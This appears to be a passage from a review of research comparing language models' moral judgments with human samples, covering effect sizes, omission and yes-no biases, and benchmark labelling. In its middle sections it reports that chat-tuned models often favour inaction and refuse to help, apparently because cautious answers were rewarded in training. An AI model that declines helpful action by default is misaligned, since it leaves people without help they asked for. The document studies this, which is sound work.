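Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, using short stories to probe moral and legal concepts. One experiment tested an explanation of why people see an event as more of a cause when it breaks a norm. How well the models matched people varied between experiments, and GPT-4 was the closest match overall.

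Even where the models' answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate effects that people show. Almeida and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' answers varying less than people's. They had seen Park and colleagues' results and chose settings that make answers more random. For GPT-4, they raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from its default of 1 to 1.2.

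Low variation in answers inflates the effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose that people and a model both rate a deliberate harm one point worse than an accidental one. If the standard deviation is 2 for people's ratings and 0.5 for the model's, d is 0.5 for the people and 2 for the model. The model's effect looks four times as large, although the difference in ratings is one point for both.

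Changing the sample can alter d in the same way. If a national sample's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4, because it included a wider range of ages and opinions, d would fall from 0.5 to about 0.42 even though the difference was still one point. The model would then seem to exaggerate slightly more. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also reporting the difference in scale points.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) reports the most extreme numbers. It uses 60 scenarios written by Greene and colleagues for earlier research. Each is an everyday choice with no moral stakes, an "impersonal" dilemma such as the switch case, or a "personal" dilemma such as the footbridge case. According to an earlier version, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), the 30 human participants came from Prolific, had to be fluent in English and had an average age of 34. Two GPT-3.5 models,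 davinci-002 and davinci-003, answered each scenario 30 times.

People and both models endorsed the sacrifice more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. The effect size was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for davinci-002 and 12.11 for davinci-003.

An effect size as large as 12 mostly reflects how little the runs varied. The gap between two endorsement rates can't exceed 100 points, so d can reach 12 only if the standard deviation is about 8 points or less. Thirty runs of one model differ only by chance, whereas thirty people differ in age, temperament and convictions.

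The human figure is also imprecise. Garcia and colleagues report a t-value of 2.8, which implies a 95% interval for d of very roughly 0.2 to 1.2. Even allowing for this imprecision, the models' effects, measured by d, are stronger than people's. This would probably also be true with a national sample, since a more varied group of people would tend to have a lower d. There is stronger support for the claim that the effects run in the same direction in people and models, because Klein and colleagues' samples so consistently distinguished redirecting from pushing. However, the personal and impersonal scenarios are different stories, so the result can't be attributed to personal force alone.

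The two versions of the study use the same sample and agree on all three effect sizes, but they disagree about the levels. The 2024 version reported that the models had much stronger utilitarian preferences than people in personal scenarios, meaning they were more willing to sacrifice one person to benefit a larger number. According to the published version, neither model was more utilitarian than people, and davinci-003 was less so in personal scenarios. A reader who relied on the 2024 version would have been wrong about the level, though not about the contrast.

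### Dilemmas shown as pictures

A household robot would face moral choices as scenes rather than text, so *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. It used 23 dilemmas, each in eight variants covering every combination of whether the harm involved personal force, whether it was a means or a side effect, and whether the person deciding stood to gain.

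In each of three conditions, the models had to say yes or no to acting. In the text condition, they read a description. In the image condition, they saw a picture in the style of a simple video game, with the dilemma written on it. In the caption condition, each model first described the picture and copied out its text, then answered from its own description. The caption condition separates the effect of extra detail from the effect of vision.

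For two of the models, Yang and colleagues give the change in the log odds of acting when the harm is a means:

| | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |

If these coefficients compare the two versions directly, a model that would otherwise act half the time would act 40% of the time at −0.42 and 54% at +0.15. Llama was less likely to act when doing so meant using someone as a means, but only when the dilemma was presented as text rather than as a picture. Misreading is an unlikely explanation, because all six models could copy out the text in these pictures with at least 95% similarity.

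Yang and colleagues had no human participants and relied on earlier research, including Bago and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries, to describe what people do. Their study therefore supports conclusions about direction only. For a rough idea of size, the fall from 64% to 53% in Klein and colleagues' looping-track test is a change of −0.46 in log odds, close to Llama's −0.42. This may well be a coincidence, since many of the 23 dilemmas don't weigh lives against lives, and some are about loyalty or fairness.

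The reversals in the image condition are small, but people showed no clear reversal in data from Klein and colleagues or from Awad and colleagues, whose participants also saw pictures. A national sample would be very unlikely to show that people are more willing to act when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect. The fairest test would be to show people the same pictures that the models saw.

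The study reports less about personal force. The statistical model includes it, but the main results cover only intention and self-benefit, and Yang and colleagues plotted only statistically significant effects. Evidence on whether these newer models respond to personal force as people do has to come from footbridge results in other studies, which don't separate personal force from intention.

### Models that discuss the dilemma first

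In all of these tests, the model answered alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared solo answers with those of groups, in which two or three copies of the same model discussed a dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. The study tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and each agent rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

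Groups of models rated harming some people to benefit a larger number as more acceptable than solo models did. The coefficient was 0.31 overall and 0.59 in personal dilemmas, with no significant change in impersonal dilemmas. In the kind of statistical model Keshmirian and colleagues fitted, 0.59 means discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. All six language models showed the shift, though GPT-4.1 showed it clearly only in groups of three.

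This contrast compares models with models, so it does not depend on a human reference sample. It does affect how to read the other studies in this section. If a model starts out judging personal harm more harshly than impersonal harm, discussion will narrow the gap, because it raises acceptability ratings only for personal harm. The gap measured in a solo model may therefore be too large for the same model working in a team.

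Keshmirian and colleagues use human data only to compare the models' shift with the shift in groups of people. They cite several earlier experiments in which people also became more utilitarian in groups, so the claim about the shift's direction doesn't depend on a single sample. Their claim that the shift has different causes in models and in people is less secure. It relies on a 2025 experiment that traced the human shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences, while an earlier study had proposed that being in a group reduces stress. A new human sample could change which explanation looks right.

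The evidence from models is also unsettled. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone, including strangers), but their estimates for individual models are negative for five of the six. Their results fit a greater willingness to do direct harm better, since groups scored significantly higher on that measure for every model except Qwen3.

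### Forecasts checked against national samples

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans as its human reference. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how such a sample would answer under each experimental condition, then subtracted one condition's simulated answers from the other's to predict the effect. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones.

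The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model wasn't just recalling results. Recall is hard to rule out with the trolley problem, which must appear in the training data thousands of times.

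Despite the high correlation, the predicted effects were systematically too large. In a commentary on the study, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that they were about twice the size of the actual effects.

These results concern forecasts of other people's answers, not the model's own judgment. A model could accurately predict how Americans react to the footbridge case and still reject every sacrifice itself. Hewitt and colleagues' archive also wasn't built around moral dilemmas. But as in Almeida and colleagues' experiments, the effects usually have the right direction and are too large. Since the people in the archive came from national samples, the exaggeration can't be due only to comparing models with crowdworkers.

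A twofold exaggeration is also larger than most differences between samples. Effects in Coppock's MTurk repeats were a median of 66% as large as those in national samples. If, pessimistically, the whole shortfall was due to the sample, a model whose effect is 2 times the crowdworkers' would have an effect 2 × 0.66 = 1.3 times the national sample's, and would still respond more strongly than people. A model at 1.2 times the crowdworkers' effect would be at 0.8 times the national one, which would reverse the conclusion. As a rough guide, a claim that a model overreacts is fairly safe when its effect is more than 1.5 times the crowdworkers', and unreliable below that. The 66% figure comes from political attitudes, and moral contrasts could vary more.

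Interactions, in which one feature changes the effect of another, are riskier than simple contrasts. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence for the best-known interaction in this area, between personal force and intention, only in their Western group. An evaluator who reported that a model does or doesn't share this interaction would therefore need to say which people the model was supposed to resemble.

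## Tests of framing and of preference for inaction

In the trolley problem, saving the larger group always requires the agent to act. A model that rejects the sacrifice may object to killing one person to save five, or it may prefer not to act. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* raises the same problem for experiments on people. Varying intention or personal force doesn't solve it, because the agent still has to act to save the five. Researchers can separate the two explanations by presenting the same pair of outcomes twice and reversing which one happens if the agent does nothing.

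### The paired-frame design

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a driver who has hit a deer. It lies badly injured on a forest road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. The pair takes three steps to build:

1. Fix two outcomes. Either the deer dies quickly or it goes on suffering.
2. Write an action frame, in which the friend waits for the driver's word. The question is whether the driver will have the friend euthanize the deer. If the answer is no, the deer goes on suffering.
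3. Write an omission frame, in which the friend is about to euthanize the deer and will go ahead unless stopped. The question is whether the driver will stop the friend. If the answer is no, the deer dies.

The model answers each frame in a separate conversation, so it can't adjust one answer to fit the other. There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Action frame | Omission frame | What happens to the deer | Meaning |
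|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies both times | Consistently for euthanasia |
| No | Yes | Suffers both times | Consistently against euthanasia |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce each pair a quarter of the time, so a 25% rate of "no" to both doesn't by itself show a preference for inaction. It helps to subtract the share of "yes" to both from the share of "no" to both. The result is a contrast. If *a* is the share of "yes" answers in action frames and *b* the share in omission frames, euthanasia happens in *a* of the action frames and 1 − *b* of the omission frames, and

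(1 − *b*) − *a* = share of "no" to both − share of "yes" to both

A model's lean towards inaction is how much more often it chooses an outcome when that outcome is the default. This lean is easier to compare with people's, because an experimenter can estimate it even when each participant sees only one frame.

"Bias" is a debatable word for saying no to both questions. Someone could do so without contradicting themselves if they thought it wrong to order a killing and also wrong to interfere with a friend who is about to carry one out.

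### Doing nothing and saying "no"

In the deer case, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that answers "no" to both questions might prefer inaction, or it might just tend to answer "no" whatever the question.

To tell a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", a researcher can keep the default the same and reverse the question. In the omission frame, the driver could be asked "Will you let your friend go ahead?" instead of "Will you stop your friend?" A model that prefers inaction should now switch to "yes", while a model drawn to the word will say "no" again. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday example, in which a roommate needs help during an important call. Answering "no" both to leaving the call and to staying on it gives opposite advice about the same situation.

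### Models compared with Americans

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, measured sensitivity to framing and preference for inaction in language models and compared them with people's. Their first study used 22 dilemmas. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 13 were moral dilemmas, some adapted from historical events, and nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct either advised on the decision or answered as a person would.

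Cheung and colleagues compared the models with 285 people, whom they call a representative US sample. Prolific's entry for the study, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), lists Prolific as the recruitment platform, so the participants were volunteers. The sample is almost certainly quota-matched rather than a probability sample. If it followed Prolific's standard 50-cell design, each cell had fewer than six people on average. Even a random sample of 285 would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on a share near 50%.

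In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did. People have an omission bias too. *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) replicated a classic 1991 demonstration of it with 313 participants.

The second study (474 participants) reworded the dilemmas and found the stronger omission bias again. It also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. The third (491 participants) found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media gives some of the sizes:

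| | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose to help others, when helping requires action | About half | About half |
| Choose to help others, when helping requires no action | About half | 99.25% |
| Gap between "yes" and "no" wordings, Reddit dilemmas | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

On questions about helping, the models' lean towards inaction was close to 50 points, while people's was close to zero. The claim that models favour inaction more than people do compares effect sizes, so it could depend on which people were sampled. Here the difference is so large that the choice of sample hardly matters, because a national probability sample would have to show an omission bias close to 50 points to match the models.

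The margin is smaller for the yes-no bias, but the conclusion would probably still hold. Even the least affected model had a gap of 9.8 points, about twice the human gap of 4.6. If a fifth of the participants had answered at random, the gap among the attentive ones would be 4.6 / 0.8, or about 5.8 points, which is still well below 9.8. The stronger claim that people have no such bias is less secure, since a larger or more varied sample might reveal a small one.

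### Are the models more altruistic?

Cheung and colleagues also concluded that models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. This claim is about levels, so it depends directly on how altruistic the 285 participants were.

The choice of problems may affect the comparison more than the choice of human participants. Averaging the two versions of the helping questions above makes the models look much more altruistic than people, at about 75% compared with 50%. But the whole difference comes from the version in which helping requires no action. A test using only the other version would find no difference, and a shift of a few points in the human sample could then make the models look either more or less altruistic than people. If the collective action problems show the same pattern, the models' apparent altruism is partly a preference for inaction.

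### Where the biases come from

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been pretrained to predict text, and the second had been fine-tuned for use as a chatbot. The third was Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

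Cheung and colleagues infer that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier told Dolan that training models on what companies and users considered good behaviour had, paradoxically, caused the biases. This may be because human raters prefer cautious replies, and doing nothing usually sounds cautious.

The comparison is between models, so the human sample doesn't affect it. Its main weakness is that it covers a single model family. A pretrained model might also look unbiased because its answers are noisy, since random answers don't lean in either direction. Centaur is more informative because it was also fine-tuned, but on different data.

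### The word "no" in newer models

The yes-no bias varies widely between models. Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception in the preprint of their study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models tend to agree, as human survey respondents do, and found that they favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

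Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 20 dilemmas, mostly from Cheung and colleagues' materials, 1.35 million times on ten newer models in 23 configurations. In the basic test, Huang asked the model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that action. Huang also reversed the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt to show whether the model's answers were biased toward a word or toward a position.

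Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias. It chose the cost-benefit option 91 points less often when "yes" stood for that option than when "no" did. The word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for 21. When the model reasoned before answering, the bias shrank by 70 points. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a slight bias towards "no" (8 points, not clearly different from zero), and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". The general claim that language models tend to say "no" is therefore out of date, though some models still do.

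One objection is that "approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites. Someone with no opinion can honestly say no to both. Huang's results make this an unlikely explanation for the largest biases. When the models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of the replies committed to one course of action, and the pull towards a word mostly disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". (Labels cause trouble of their own: Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers.)

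Huang also found that GPT-5.6 Luna strongly preferred to give an affirmative verdict, even when letters replaced the words for the verdicts. The preference was 42 points with approve/oppose questions, but fell to between 7 and 13 points, no longer clearly different from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question in Cheung and colleagues' style. So even a carefully isolated bias can depend on how the researcher reverses the question.

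Free-text answers seem to be a good way to avoid these problems. The median correlation across configurations between the decisions that models stated in their own words and their numerical ratings of the same options was 0.87. Evaluators who use free text for models would ideally use it for people too, since people's yes-or-no answers have their own quirks.

### A benchmark without people

Huang compared each model with itself, using human choice rates only as background. Lee and colleagues built OMIT, a benchmark of 218 paired scenarios, without human participants. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs, 657 of which were usable. GPT-4.1 mini then answered every pair five times, each time from the standpoint of a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. Lee and colleagues kept a pair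 if at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

They tested eight models. The last column below is the lean towards inaction, calculated from the other two.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Lean towards inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 54 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 44 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 43 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 25 points |
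| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16 points |

Lee and colleagues define the omission bias rate as how often a model answers "no" in both frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest rate, 0.063, but it isn't neutral, since it intervenes in both frames far more often than it stays out of both. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the lower rate.

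Five more models had rates from 6.0% (GPT-4o) to 25.2% (GLM-4.6). GPT-4o answered yes to both slightly more often than no to both. Yet it was one of the four models that, as a group, strongly favoured inaction in Cheung and colleagues' study. A model's omission bias evidently depends on the dilemmas and the wording.

The selection of scenarios also raises the rates. Across the eight main models, the average was 30% on the 218 chosen pairs but about 17% on a random selection from all 657. This is fine for a benchmark meant to expose the bias, but the 30% doesn't estimate how often models show it in general. Because "no" means inaction in every frame, OMIT also can't separate a bias towards inaction from a tendency to answer "no", which may account for some of the measured bias.

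OMIT has no human sample, so these rates can't change with the choice of sample, but they also can't show whether models are more biased than people. If people leaned towards inaction by 10 points on these scenarios, six of the eight models would lean further, but only three would if people leaned by 30 points. That comparison could also easily change with the human sample, since several models are only a few points apart.

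It would also be useful to have people check the scenarios. GPT-5 had instructions to keep the outcomes identical, but human readers might still see a relevant difference between the frames. In one pair, the agent decides whether to repay an old debt to a relative in one frame and whether to cancel a scheduled repayment in the other. Cancelling might feel like breaking a second commitment.

### Changing the prompt

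Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that asked the models to reason before their final answer. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
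| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The two prompts that made things worse both asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models often choose inaction at first and then justify that choice. Stating a principle first may prevent this, but not reliably. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to both 90% of the time, up from 49%.

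With direct answers, the models leaned towards inaction by 24 points on average. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average lean to roughly zero, but 28% of the pairs were still inconsistent, in part because some models now leaned towards action. Gemma 3 27B, for example, went from leaning towards inaction by 25 points to leaning towards action by 20. Because the average depends so much on the prompt, anyone who adds a human sample to OMIT will have to decide which prompt to give the models.

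## Benchmarks scored by agreement with human labels

Benchmarks without human answers, like OMIT, are unusual. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 (75%) compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, ranging from crowdworkers' labels to experts' judgments. 28 (41%) checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, so at least 11 must have done both.

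Comparing verdicts with a reference standard usually means comparing absolute levels. The standard is typically the majority label for each item, and the score is the agreement rate, often called "accuracy". Whether the score would hold for a different sample depends mostly on how the researchers chose the items.

### ETHICS, subset by subset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset that several later projects have reused. It covers justice, duties (deontology), virtues, well-being (utilitarianism) and commonsense morality. MTurk workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote and checked most of the items. The rest are longer commonsense cases from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also drew on, and the forum's users supplied the verdicts.

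| Subset | Who checked the labels | Agreement needed to keep an item | What the model must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | MTurk workers | 4 of 5 | Every item in a group |
| Deontology | MTurk workers | 4 of 5 | Every item in a group |
| Virtue | MTurk workers | 3 of 3 | Every item in a group |
| Utilitarianism | MTurk workers | Majority of 7 | The order of two scenarios |
| Commonsense, short | MTurk workers | 4 of 5 | Each item |
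| Commonsense, long | Reddit voters | 95% of at least 100 votes | Each item |

Hendrycks and colleagues also kept about 1,000 contentious items apart from the rest.

Only the commonsense subset gives a plain agreement rate. In the utilitarianism subset, a model ranks two scenarios by how well things go for the person in them. This tests the direction of a contrast, but only loosely, because the two scenarios can differ in more than one way. If a national sample found every scenario a little more pleasant than the MTurk workers did, the correct order would stay the same. A pair's label would change only if most people in the new sample preferred the other scenario.

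Each group in the justice, deontology and virtue subsets consists of near-identical cases. In one deontology item, a speaker asks whether the listener should be walking the dog soon, and the listener says no, because the dog had a walk yesterday. The model has to decide whether the excuse is reasonable. Another item might have the same question but a better excuse, such as that the dog is at the vet. A model that rejects all excuses gets no credit for a group that contains a good one, even if it is right about the others.

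Group scoring therefore rewards a model for changing its answer when the label changes, which is close to measuring a contrast. But it still compares every answer with a majority label, and it doesn't measure how strongly people or models distinguish the cases. It also makes scores look low, because a model that gets 90% of items right, with errors scattered at random, gets all four items right in only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of groups of four.

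### Why filtering protects a label

A modest shift in opinion flips a majority label only when people are closely divided, as in the invented trolley example. Researchers who remove items on which annotators disagree therefore remove most of the labels that such a shift could flip.

How well this works depends on the number of annotators, because five people can agree by chance about a question that divides the public. The table shows how often an item would pass two of the ETHICS rules if the annotators were drawn at random from the crowdworkers and judged independently. The last column shows what would happen to the label if a national sample were 10 points less likely than the crowdworkers to take the majority's side.

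| Crowdworkers on the majority side | Passes "4 of 5" | Passes "3 of 3" | After a 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 86% | 85%, same label |
| 75% | 65% | 44% | 65%, same label |
| 55% | 39% | 26% | 45%, label flips |

Almost two in five of the closely divided items pass the "4 of 5" rule. In about a third of those, the four or five who agree are in the minority, so the label contradicts what most crowdworkers think. Filtering still helps a good deal. If 20% of the original items were split 55 to 45 and the rest 95 to 5, filtering would reduce the share of closely divided items to about 9%.

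The Reddit rule is much stricter. An evenly divided case has practically no chance of getting 95% of 100 votes, and a label that 95% of people support would flip only if opinion shifted by more than 45 points. But Reddit users can read each other's comments before they give a verdict, so 100 votes contain less information than 100 independent judgments.

Filtering measures agreement only within a sample, and a case that one group judges almost unanimously can divide another. MTurk workers, for example, may agree about a religious duty because few of them are religious. A filter based on their answers would keep the item, but a more religious national sample might give it the opposite label. Researchers could identify such items only by asking the other group.

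*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 items in similar categories, also uses workers' judgments and leaves out examples on which the workers were split. Its labels should be fairly safe against small shifts within Japan, for the same reason.

A filtered benchmark mostly covers questions with obvious answers, but people are more likely to ask a chatbot about the cases that the filter removes.

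### How far an agreement rate can move

When a new sample replaces an old one, a model's agreement rate can change by at most the share of items whose majority label flips. On every other item, the model's answer faces the same label as before. For items with two possible labels:

new rate = old rate − flipped items the model used to match + flipped items it used to miss

with each term a share of all the items.

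Suppose a model matches 176 of 200 labels (88%), and relabeling by a national sample flips 10 of the 200 (5%). The model's agreement rate would fall to 83% if it had matched all 10 of the original labels, or rise to 93% if it had matched none. If it had matched seven, it would lose seven matches and gain three, ending at 172 of 200 (86%).

A comparison between two models is more fragile, because a flipped label can lower one model's score and raise the other's. The lead can therefore change by up to twice the share of flipped items. In the example, a 12-point lead would be safe, but a 3-point lead might not be.

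Evaluators can use this rule without rerunning any model. They can ask a national sample to judge a random selection of items, with enough people per item to establish the majority, and count how many labels flip. If none of 300 randomly chosen labels flipped, the share of labels that would flip in the whole benchmark would very probably be below 1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested labels from a second country by having 10 MTurk workers in India judge each short commonsense item. The workers' answers agreed with the existing labels 93.9% of the time. If this means that the majority answer matched the existing label on 93.9% of items, switching to the Indian workers' labels could change a model's agreement rate on these items by at most 6.1 percentage points.

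This is good evidence that the short commonsense labels are robust. American crowdworkers probably differ less from American adults in general than from Indian crowdworkers, so a national sample of Americans might flip fewer than 6% of the labels. But both groups of crowdworkers did English-language tasks on MTurk, so the check can't detect differences from the general public that the two groups share.

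The subsets that score whole groups are more sensitive to flipped labels, because one flipped label can change the result for its group. If 5% of items flip and no two are in the same group of four, 20% of the groups contain a flipped label, and a model's score could move by as much as 20 points. Scoring near-identical cases together makes the test more demanding, but the result is still less stable than a contrast.

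### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi's training data as the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. About 1.5 million of these come from one dataset, Social Chemistry, and 21,000 come from ETHICS. The people who made the judgments were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

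Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi had been trained on judgments from the same kind of people, while GPT-4 had no special training on their views, so some of Delphi's lead probably reflects how well it had learned this group's habits. By the rule above, the lead of 13.3 points could disappear only if a new sample flipped at least 6.7% of the labels.

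A sample from another country could easily disagree with the crowdworkers on some topics. Delphi classifies eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. A national sample of Americans would be less likely to disagree with the crowdworkers about this, but it might disagree on questions where young and educated people have unusual views.

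Jiang and colleagues also report a contrast. They wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple action, such as ignoring a phone call during working hours or ignoring one from a friend after a fight. When the context changed people's judgment, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when they also counted the size of the change. The result about direction, which the paper reports in one sentence, is the one most likely to hold for a national sample.

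### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can match a majority label for reasons that the majority would not give. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for a verdict and a reason on 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each of the five areas. Three annotators from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items.

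The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well, most clearly in deontology. In one item, the excuse for not paying cash at a toll booth is that the person stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the deontology items, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

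Some of the other evidence supports the claim that models' reasons are more uniform than people's better than the claim that models reason in an alien way. In deontology, annotators and models could also select moral principles such as promise-keeping or respect. The overlap between a person's selection and a model's was only 0.235, on a scale where 1 means identical selections. But the overlap between two people was just 0.265, so a model resembled a person almost as much as another person did. The overlap between leading models was much higher, at 0.478. In commonsense morality, the person–model overlap was 0.350 and the person–person overlap was 0.420.

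The choice of reasons also depends on who the annotators are, perhaps more than the verdicts do. With five annotators, one person's habit of choosing "irrelevant" could noticeably change the human profile. That probably doesn't fully explain a difference of 20 or 30 points in deontology, but the smaller differences could well disappear with other annotators.

The verdicts are not entirely secure either. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time. If a share *u* of the items was unanimous and the rest split two to one, one of the three pairs agreed on each split item, so

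*u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.881

and *u* is about 0.82. Roughly 18% of the labels therefore rested on a two-to-one vote, and many of those could flip with three different annotators from the same population. The three leading models are only 0.6 points apart, or about three items in 500, so their order means nothing. Their lead over the weakest open model, at 78.5%, is about 10 points, which is harder to attribute to the annotators but still not beyond the reach of the rule.

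Machidon and colleagues chose items that called for moral judgment, because they considered many of the original items too shallow. This choice makes the comparison of reasons more interesting, but it may also have brought back some of the disagreement that the original filter was meant to remove.

### Scoring the whole split

A majority label is the same for an act that 51% of people accept as for one that everybody accepts. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) kept the full split of judgments in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected dilemmas from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used, along with individual commenters' verdicts on whether the writer's behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts, and the researchers kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

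The researchers asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgment of it. The score is the average gap between the share of people and the share of model runs that answered "acceptable". It was 0.23 for OpenAI's o1, 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.34 for the worst model, DBRX. A panel that drew its answers from several models did slightly better than any single model, at 0.22. Gaps were small on dilemmas where people nearly all agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, models often gave the same verdict almost every time, and the gap reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models.

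This score is quite different from the rate of agreement with the majority. The dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have an agreement rate of 100%, but its gap would equal the share of people in the minority, or about 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 points in the five bands. Its average gap would be 25 points, the same as GPT-4o-mini's. A model with a middling gap could therefore have a perfect agreement rate or a much lower one.

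The gap is also more sensitive to the human sample than majority agreement is. Suppose a model always says "acceptable" about two dilemmas, and 95% of volunteers accept the behaviour in one and 75% in the other. In a stricter national sample, the figures are 85% and 65%. The model agrees with the majority on both dilemmas in both samples, but its average gap rises from 15 points to 25. Filtering out contested dilemmas wouldn't prevent this, because the gap changes even when opinion is far from evenly split.

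The average gap can change by at most the average size of the shifts in the human share, regardless of their direction. A shift of 10 points on every dilemma could take a model from 0.25 to anywhere between 0.15 and 0.35, a range wider than the difference between the best and worst models. The order of the models might stay the same, since a stricter sample would raise the gap for all models that tend to say "acceptable", but the claim that a particular model is 25 points away from people would no longer hold.

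Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's users are more online and more expressive than the general population. They also told models to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and genders, but this didn't improve on the best results without those instructions.

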